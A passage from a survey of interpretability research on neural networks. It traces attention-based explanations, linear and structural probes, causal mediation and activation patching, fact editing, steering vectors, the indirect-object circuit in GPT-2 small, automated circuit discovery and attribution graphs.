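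The adversarial models also support Jain and Wallace to some extent. On IMDB, one of them had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Such models were harder to find than adversarial weights for single texts, but Wiegreffe and Pinter say their existence should give pause to anyone who hopes to find the one true explanation in attention.

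### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately describes how the model reached its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. For example, a heat map that highlights "waste" in a review is highly plausible, and would remain so even if the model had actually responded to the review's length.

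Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations, and argued that if two very different heat maps lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. This is clearly right for plausible explanations, though testing plausibility requires human judges, whom neither paper used. The two papers are closer on faithful explanations than their titles suggest, because Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that alternative heat maps would matter, provided that a real model produces them.

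*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist to explain predictions. This is a reasonable question for a user who wants a score for each word, although saliency methods had also failed tests.

Researchers have continued to use attention weights as explanations despite the criticism. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and uses Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument to defend treating its attention scores over sentences as explanations. It also removes the most attended sentences and checks whether the prediction changes. This is better than relying on the heat map alone, but Serrano and Smith's results show that a ranking can pass such a test and still be worse than another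 ranking of the same inputs.

### Adapting the scores to transformers

None of the three 2019 studies tested a transformer language model. They used classifiers with one attention layer, or examined only the last attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads might behave differently. They added that a change in the predicted class is too crude a measure for a language model, because its output covers a whole vocabulary and its top prediction may change for almost any reason.

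Transformers nevertheless have a problem similar to that of recurrent encoders. After the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains information from other positions. A head in layer 20 that attends to "waste" reads the residual stream at that word's position, and the information there may have little to do with the word. Researchers have proposed several corrections.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) took into account the size of what a head copies. An attention share says how much of a vector the head takes, but the vector may be very small. Elhage and colleagues used a version of this correction to draw their attention patterns, multiplying each share by the length of the value vector:

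Aᵢⱼ · ‖vⱼ‖.

Heads often attend to a default position, such as the first token, when no other token is relevant. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to a first token with a value vector of length 0.1, and 30% to a name with a value vector of length 2. Multiplying each attention weight by the vector's length gives corrected scores of 0.07 for the first token and 0.6 for the name, whereas the attention weights alone would have wrongly ranked the first token higher.

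Attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) accounts for how information mixes across positions by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, adjusted for what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. If position 9 gives 60% of its attention to position 5, and position 5 gave half of its attention to position 2 in the layer below, this path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to position 2's score. The method assumes that attention only passes content along, and it ignores what the MLP layers do to it.

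Other researchers returned to relevance propagation. Its original rules divide a sum among its parts, but attention multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. Chefer and colleagues (2021) combined relevance scores with gradients in each attention layer, and AttnLRP (2024) added rules for the softmax and for the multiplications. These methods cover more of the calculation than rollout does, but they still produce only one score per token.

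### When a head's pattern can be read directly

The *Mathematical Framework* makes the dispute more precise, at least for attention-only transformers. When a head acts alone, reading token embeddings and writing straight to the next-token scores, its attention pattern can be interpreted directly. The pattern becomes misleading when heads compose, because an earlier head can then affect where a later head attends or what it copies.

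The induction head on "Dursley" is an example of both. Its attention pattern correctly points to "ley", but the previous-token head's pattern does not show that the induction head depends on that head. Rollout would give the first "urs" some credit, because a path of attention leads back to it through "ley". But it would treat the information from "urs" as part of what the induction head copied, when that information had helped the head choose "ley".

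Gradients can fail on the same example, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If a head gives a share A of its attention to a position, the gradient of that share with respect to the position's score is

A(1 − A).

With a share of 83%, this is about 0.14. With a share of 99.9%, it is about 0.001. A small change to the key then has almost no effect, so the first "urs", which the key represents, receives almost no importance. The closer the share is to 100%, the less gradient saliency shows about how the induction head found its target. Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input network has the same kind of flat region, but induction heads are components of actual language models. Integrated gradients might recover some of the missing importance, since its path can pass through states where the head's attention is less concentrated, but this would require feeding the model embeddings that don't correspond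 to any text.

How often this matters depends on how much a model relies on composition. Elhage and colleagues found cases where composition seemed very important, and MLP layers can also transform what a head has copied. Researchers who call their work mechanistic still publish attention patterns as maps of which tokens mattered, but Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that these researchers now more often support the maps by intervening in the model.

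## Probing and causal intervention in language research

Probes and activation patching are now standard tools for studying language models. Language researchers were using both by 2020, before Elhage and colleagues published their first transformer paper. Neither method came from the circuits work on InceptionV1, though some related methods came from other vision research groups.

### Linear probes

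A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If h is the list of activations, the probe predicts a label with

softmax(Wh + b),

and training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without changing it.

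Alain and Bengio tried probes on image classifiers, including Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1. On another classifier, ResNet-50, a probe on the output of the first block misclassified 94% of the validation images. The error fell at almost every block, to 31% at the last. A later layer can't contain more information about an image than the pixels do, but the error can still fall because a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as a list of computer codes, which contains everything in the picture but which a person couldn't interpret quickly enough to escape the lion.

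A probe can do well for reasons unrelated to the network's training. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Language researchers began using linear probes at about the same time. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) lists two language papers from 2016 alongside Alain and Bengio's. The image probes predicted the classes that the network was trained to recognise, whereas language researchers mostly probed for properties that their networks had not been trained to predict, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

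### Linguistic levels in BERT

BERT is a transformer that learns mainly by filling in missing words, and unlike GPT, it can use the text on both sides of a word. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order as the steps in older language software, from parts of speech through grammar to meaning.

For each of eight tasks, they trained a series of probes. The first could use only the word embeddings, and each later one could also use one more layer. If Δₗ is the improvement in score from adding layer l, the average layer at which the task is solved is

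Σ l · Δₗ / Σ Δₗ.

For example, if layer 2 adds 6 points and layer 10 adds 2, the weighted average layer is (2 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 8 = 4.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, information about parts of speech appeared first in the sequence of layers, followed by information about phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was much the same in the 12-layer version. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

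This order is only an average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Which layers seem to handle a task also depends on the measure. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, because many examples are easy to guess, but probes with access to all the layers relied mainly on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

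### Syntax trees as distances

A part-of-speech probe predicts one label per word, but a sentence also has a structure that connects its words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef has no food, not the store. A syntax tree represents this by linking "was" directly to "chef". *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that the distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "chef" is at distance 1 from "was" and "store" is at distance 4. These distances are enough to reconstruct the tree, except for the direction of its links.

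Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's activations encode such distances. Their probe is a matrix B, which defines the squared distance between the activations of words i and j as

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training fits a single B for all sentences, so that these squared distances match the distances in trees drawn by people. Suppose B moves "was" to (0, 0), "chef" to (1, 0) and "ran" to (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 from "was" to "chef", 1 from "chef" to "ran" and 2 from "was" to "ran", as in the tree. The unsquared distance from "was" to "ran" would be 1.41.

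To turn the distances back into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words using the set of links with the shortest total length. This recovered 82.5% of the true links at layer 15 of the larger BERT. Linking each word to the next recovers 48.9%, and the best baseline, which passed word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, recovered 59.8%. A more complex probe would almost certainly have recovered more, but Hewitt and Manning wanted to test a strict claim about the geometry of the activations.

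Letting B use more than 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions did not improve the results further, so syntax seems to occupy a small subspace of BERT's residual stream. The structural probe is still in use. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it together with an extension that also predicts the direction and type of each link.

### Attention heads with grammatical roles

Language researchers also studied individual attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of the 144 heads in the smaller BERT model as a classifier that needs no training. A head's prediction for a word is the other word that receives the most attention.

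One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while always choosing the word at the best fixed distance gave only 40.0%. Another head linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the fixed-distance baseline. The baseline matters because some relations are easy to predict from distance alone. A head for verb particles was right 99.1% of the time, but the baseline already reached 91.4%.

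No single attention head was good at grammar as a whole. The best reached 34.5% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always chose the word at a fixed distance. A probe that combined the attention of all the heads with word embeddings reached 77%, so the information was spread over many heads.

Many attention heads in BERT seem to attend by default to a token that only separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues found that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to this token hardly affected BERT's predictions.

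These results show what heads attend to, but not whether the model needs them. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, addressed this by removing heads from translation models. They first identified heads that attended to a neighbouring word, to a word in a particular grammatical relation or to the rarest words in the sentence. They then multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

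translation loss + λ Σ P(gᵢ ≠ 0).

Removing 38 of the 48 attention heads in the encoder of an English–Russian translation model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads with positional and grammatical roles were among the last removed, which is good evidence that these roles matter for translation. However, the encoder's weights kept changing as heads were removed, so the remaining heads may have learned some of the removed heads' functions. Ten heads are therefore enough after retraining, but the original model may have relied on more.

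### Probes that learn the task themselves

The main objection to probing is that the probe itself may learn a distinction that researchers then attribute to the model. If the activations identify each word, a powerful enough probe could memorise the usual part of speech of every word in its training data. It would then score well even if the model had never separated nouns from verbs.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for instance, whatever the sentence. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, the probe has to memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is

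accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from shortly before BERT. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The more complex probe was much better at memorising but practically no better at the real task. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

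Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to identify.

Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that activations may contain information useful for the control task even when the labels are random. A label that depends only on the word is easier to learn from activations that identify the word clearly, so low selectivity may partly reflect the model rather than the probe.

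Even a perfectly selective probe would leave open whether the model uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues had shown that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require at all. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues therefore removed a property from the activations and measured how BERT's word predictions changed. If a linear probe finds the property along a direction w of length 1, the removal is

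h′ = h − (wᵀh)w.

For a representation h = (2, 1) and a linear probe with weights w = (0.6, 0.8), the probe outputs 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the same probe outputs zero. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so the procedure trains another probe and repeats the subtraction until linear probes can no longer detect it.

A probe's accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much a model's predictions depended on the property being probed. Deleting the directions that encode the property tests this dependence, which probes alone cannot do. But deleting many directions can also remove unrelated information that shares them, so the effect must be compared with that of deleting random directions.

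### Causal mediation in one sentence

Removing a property from a whole layer doesn't show which components use it. To find out, Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, in 2020. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's effect comes from lowering blood pressure. Vig and colleagues measured how much of a word's effect on GPT-2's predictions passes through a particular neuron or attention head.

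One of their examples of gender bias starts with "The nurse said that", which the model can continue with "he" or "she". They measured the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she)

and compared it with the ratio after replacing "nurse" with "man". Suppose, with invented numbers, that y is 0.2 for "nurse" and 10 for "man". If z is the activation of one neuron, there are three effects to calculate:

- The total effect compares the two sentences: 10 / 0.2 − 1 = 49.
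- The indirect effect keeps "nurse" in the sentence but gives z the value it has for "man". If this raises y to 0.5, the effect is 0.5 / 0.2 − 1 = 1.5.
- The direct effect puts "man" in the sentence but holds z at its value for "nurse". If y is then 9.5, the effect is 9.5 / 0.2 − 1 = 46.5.

The indirect effect is small, so little of the influence passes through this neuron. In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to 48, slightly less than the total effect. The two need not sum to the total in a non-linear network, because the neuron's influence can depend on the rest of the network.

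Vig and colleagues applied the method to several sizes of GPT-2. The larger models were generally more sensitive to gender stereotypes. The effect passed through a small part of each network, and the most important attention heads were mostly in the middle layers. These results are causal, but they cover only short, artificial sentences about occupations and two pronouns.

### From mediation to activation patching

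Calculating the indirect effect is already activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig and colleagues and Atticus Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020, with first using the technique on neural networks. One advantage over ablation is that the new value comes from a real input. But the resulting combination of activations is still artificial, because no single sentence would normally produce all of them.

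Geiger and colleagues called their version an interchange intervention and used it to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers hypothesize that a certain group of neurons stores the sum of the first two. They run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but replace the activations of those neurons with their values from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should calculate 9 + 3 and answer 12.

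This test is stricter than checking whether a component matters, because researchers must predict the exact wrong answer that the intervention should cause. They also need a hypothesis before they start. Later researchers used patching to search for circuits as well as to test hypotheses about them.

Researchers now combine patching with probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict which states will recover an answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. This is a form of Hewitt and Liang's control, with position in place of word identity. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5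 7B, all 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

### From image generators to facts in GPT

David Bau and his colleagues also moved from studying vision networks to studying language models. *Network Dissection* (2017) matched neurons in image networks with labelled concepts. It compared the regions where a neuron was most active with regions that people had labelled as, for example, lamps. The score was the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered together. If the neuron's region covers 100 pixels, the lamp covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60 / 120 = 0.5.

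Network Dissection gave the field an automatic measure of interpretability three years before the Circuits thread, but it could find only concepts in its labelled collection. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's activations, fewer of the resulting directions matched a concept. This is independent evidence that single neurons in vision networks are special.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues moved from labelling neurons to changing a network's weights. Working on networks that generate images, they treated a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. To change one rule, such as what the network draws on top of a tower, they looked for a small change to W that gives the key a new value v* and affects other keys as little as possible. In the simplest case, where all directions are equally common among the other keys, the new matrix is

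W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

A key perpendicular to k still returns its old value. If k = (1, 0), the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% as much as the value for k. The edited network could generate images of towers with trees growing from their tops.

The ROME paper (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treated an MLP layer in GPT models as a memory for facts. It also used patching. The researchers added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "the Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored one internal activation at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, often brought the answer back. By editing an MLP layer in this region, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences worded differently from the one used for the edit.

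This paper brought together the vision and language lines of research. Yonatan Belinkov, one of its co-authors, had also worked with Vig on the mediation study and is a founder of BlackboxNLP, the language researchers' workshop.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between a layer's importance in patching and how well editing that layer worked. For a given fact, the layers that patching identified as important were not generally the best ones to edit, and knowing which layer was edited predicted success much better than the patching results did. One plausible reason is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can introduce a new answer even if the old one came from elsewhere. Patching still shows which activations carry information about the subject, but a successful edit is weak evidence that the model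 stored the fact in the edited weights.

### Concept vectors and steering vectors

Probes can also provide directions for experiments. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", for image classifiers. To study the concept of stripes, a researcher collects striped images and random ones, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The direction v that points towards the striped images is the concept vector. The sensitivity of the "zebra" score S to stripes is then

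∇S(h) · v,

which is positive if moving the activations slightly towards v would raise the score. TCAV reports the share of zebra images for which this is the case. Repeating the procedure with random images in place of striped ones guards against directions that have an effect by chance.

Steering a language model, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, does not require a sparse autoencoder. In the simplest version of a steering vector, a researcher subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, and adds a multiple of the difference:

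h′ = h + α(h₊ − h₋).

Turner and colleagues used steering in 2023 to change the tone or topic of a model's text, with pairs such as "Love" and "Hate". In 2022, Subramani and colleagues had already found vectors that made GPT-2 produce chosen sentences. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the idea to arithmetic with word embeddings, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Steering therefore originated in language research independently of the feature directions in vision networks.

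A successful steering vector shows that a direction can influence the output, which a probe alone does not show. But a large enough steering coefficient α can push activations far outside their normal range, so the model may never use that direction in the same way without steering.

### The charge of rediscovery

As more people from the circuits tradition began to study language models, language researchers complained that the newcomers were presenting old methods as new. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected some of these complaints. In 2023, Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and Belinkov wrote that a paper on interpreting and controlling models through their representations had ignored about five years of earlier work.

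Their most concrete example is activation patching. In an influential 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda attributed the technique to the ROME paper, although Vig and Geiger had used it two years earlier. He also classified patching as mechanistic but ROME as not, a distinction that is hard to justify by the methods of the two.

Different publishing habits explain part of the problem. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums or at invitation-only workshops, which many language researchers did not follow. Popular introductions to the field often started their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to look for BERT studies from 2019.

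According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's summary, the reply is that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The goals did differ somewhat. Tenney and colleagues started with categories from linguistics and asked where BERT encoded them. Olah, in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, wanted to read algorithms from the weights and understand them well enough to write the weights by hand. The units of analysis also differed, since a probe usually examines a whole layer, whereas a circuit consists of particular components and their connections.

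Induction heads are the best case for this reply. Clark and colleagues had found four heads in BERT that gave more than half their attention to the previous token, but they had not shown how another head could use such a head's output to continue a repeated phrase. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of single heads. Olsson and colleagues cite Clark's and Voita's papers, so the charge of ignoring earlier research does not apply equally to everyone.

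The reply is weaker for the many later studies that look for a concept along a direction, patch activations or steer a model. These studies often share the older work's goals and units of analysis, and often face the same objections. For example, recent proposals to check sparse autoencoder features by intervening in the model repeat the argument that led Elazar and colleagues to move from probing for a property to removing it.

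## Tracing circuits in full-size language models

Activation patching changed what researchers meant by a circuit. Olah and colleagues had read the curve circuit in InceptionV1 from its weights, so their account of it applied to every image. A circuit in a language model is usually a set of components that mattered when researchers intervened on one task, or even one prompt, and it may not apply to any other text. The change makes sense because attention connects different positions in different texts, and superposition fills the weights with meaningless connections.

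### Mary and John in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit of this kind is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scores "Mary" higher than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The scores differ by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

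A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Redwood Research, found 26 heads that do roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads do the same job by attending to "went", the word after the first "John", with help from previous-token heads.
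2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record from the second "John". They change the queries of later heads so that those heads avoid "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching measures all of a head's effects, including those through later heads. To isolate a head's direct effect on one target, such as the next-token scores, they used a variant called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, but used the head's output from the other sentence on the direct paths to the target. A large drop in the score difference meant the path mattered.

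This identified three name movers, which gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, found four S-inhibition heads, and continued tracing back towards the input.

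The induction heads were a surprise because the model uses them here to point to a position rather than to continue a repeated phrase. Knowing what a head does on one kind of text therefore isn't enough to predict what it does on another. Wang and colleagues also found "negative" name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

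### Gaps in the circuit

To test whether the 26 heads were enough, the researchers replaced each remaining head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original score difference, a measure they call faithfulness.

A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, encouraged this redundancy.

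A complete circuit should respond to damage in the same way as the whole model. If F is the average score difference, C the circuit, M the model and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original difference.

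A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. The simpler circuit did worse when the researchers removed random sets of heads, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete. The scores also cover only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact. The model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first one.

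The circuit relies on finding the duplicated name, so the researchers tried to mislead the model by adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". The researchers concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

The circuit is now a doubtful test for automated researchers, because it is so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the "canonical" heads from the published work but wrongly credits that work to Anthropic.

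### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the circuit by hand took a lot of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes such projects in three steps. Researchers choose a task and a way to measure success, decide how finely to divide the network, and then patch until only the necessary connections remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching.

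ACDC starts at the output. For each connection into a component, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the behaviour in question. If G is the full model, H the current circuit and D the difference between two sets of predictions, the connection stays out of the circuit if

D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ.

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher one gives a smaller circuit. ACDC then repeats the procedure for earlier components.

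In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The automated method ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The result is encouraging, but the test compares ACDC with a manually found circuit that may itself be incomplete.

The result can also depend heavily on the replacement values. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits were therefore known. ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros but did poorly with values from corrupted inputs. For trained models, however, they prefer values from another real input, which are less likely than zeros or averages to put the network into an unnatural state. No replacement works best everywhere, and people still have to work out what each component in the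 circuit does.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. If a is an activation, a′ its value from the other input and M the measure of success, the estimate is

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

For example, if the activation changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

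The estimate assumes that M changes at a constant rate. Like gradient saliency, it can therefore miss effects where M levels off, for instance when a head gives nearly all its attention to one position. To avoid this, *AtP* (2024) calculates the actual change in the attention share and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for individual connections and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the real size. The paper still argues that attribution patching is better than automated circuit discovery at finding circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to curvature and corrects for it with a second-order term.

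A good result for attribution patching on one model may not apply to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested the method on two models that control robots. In one, its estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real patches. In the other, for one type of change, it predicted the largest positive effect where real patching had a negative one. Attribution patching is useful for making a shortlist, but the items on it still need to be tested with real patches.

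### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic took a different approach and built a substitute model in which linear attribution is exact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can take the place of the neurons. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

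ŷₗ = Σₖ Wₖₗ aₖ, summed over the layers k ≤ l.

Here aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Wₖₗ contains the directions they write at layer l.

Replacing all the MLP layers in this way gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer transformer, a replacement model with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or very confident.

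To study a particular prompt, the researchers first correct the replacement model for it. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the original model, and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The corrected model is built to give exactly the original's output, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

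With these parts fixed, the influence of feature s on feature t is simply

Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up all the linear paths between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a third feature, another has 3 and 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.2. The third feature's input is then 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the output. Even after the researchers remove the least influential parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. They therefore group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

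Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one ends there. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why Claude refused.

Because attention patterns are held fixed, a graph also shows what attention heads copy (their OV circuits) but not why they attend where they do (their QK circuits). When Claude was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues later addressed part of this problem by breaking attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features.

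### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas and capital-name features together activate features for saying "Austin". The shorter route bypasses Texas.

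To test this account in the original model, the researchers pushed groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and looked for California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step because, as in Geiger's interchange interventions, the hypothesis predicted a particular wrong answer. Some replacements that were not US states also worked but had to be activated more strongly, so they may fit less naturally into the circuit.

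The tests are not fully independent of the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They regard changes in the model's answer as the best evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also report usually trying several ranges of layers and using the one with the largest effect.

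Broader checks gave mixed results. In the 18-layer model, features' influence on one another ranked in much the same order in the graphs as in experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when the researchers made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects were similar only at first and diverged considerably over later layers. A graph may therefore have errors in the details between the main steps even when it describes those steps correctly.

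Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in them the graphs show only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic has since released tools for tracing circuits in open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations.

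### Circuits for more than one prompt

Transcoders also have weights that are the same for every prompt and connect one feature to another, so in principle researchers could read them as they had read InceptionV1's. But many of the largest weights connect unrelated features, because millions of features share the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by counting a connection more when its two features are often active together. This also hides real inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active when the other is.

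The analysis worked better on a narrow subject, sums of two numbers below 100, where most of the connections made sense. To calculate 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. One feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as though both numbers ended in 6, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete even for addition.

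### Training a model with few connections

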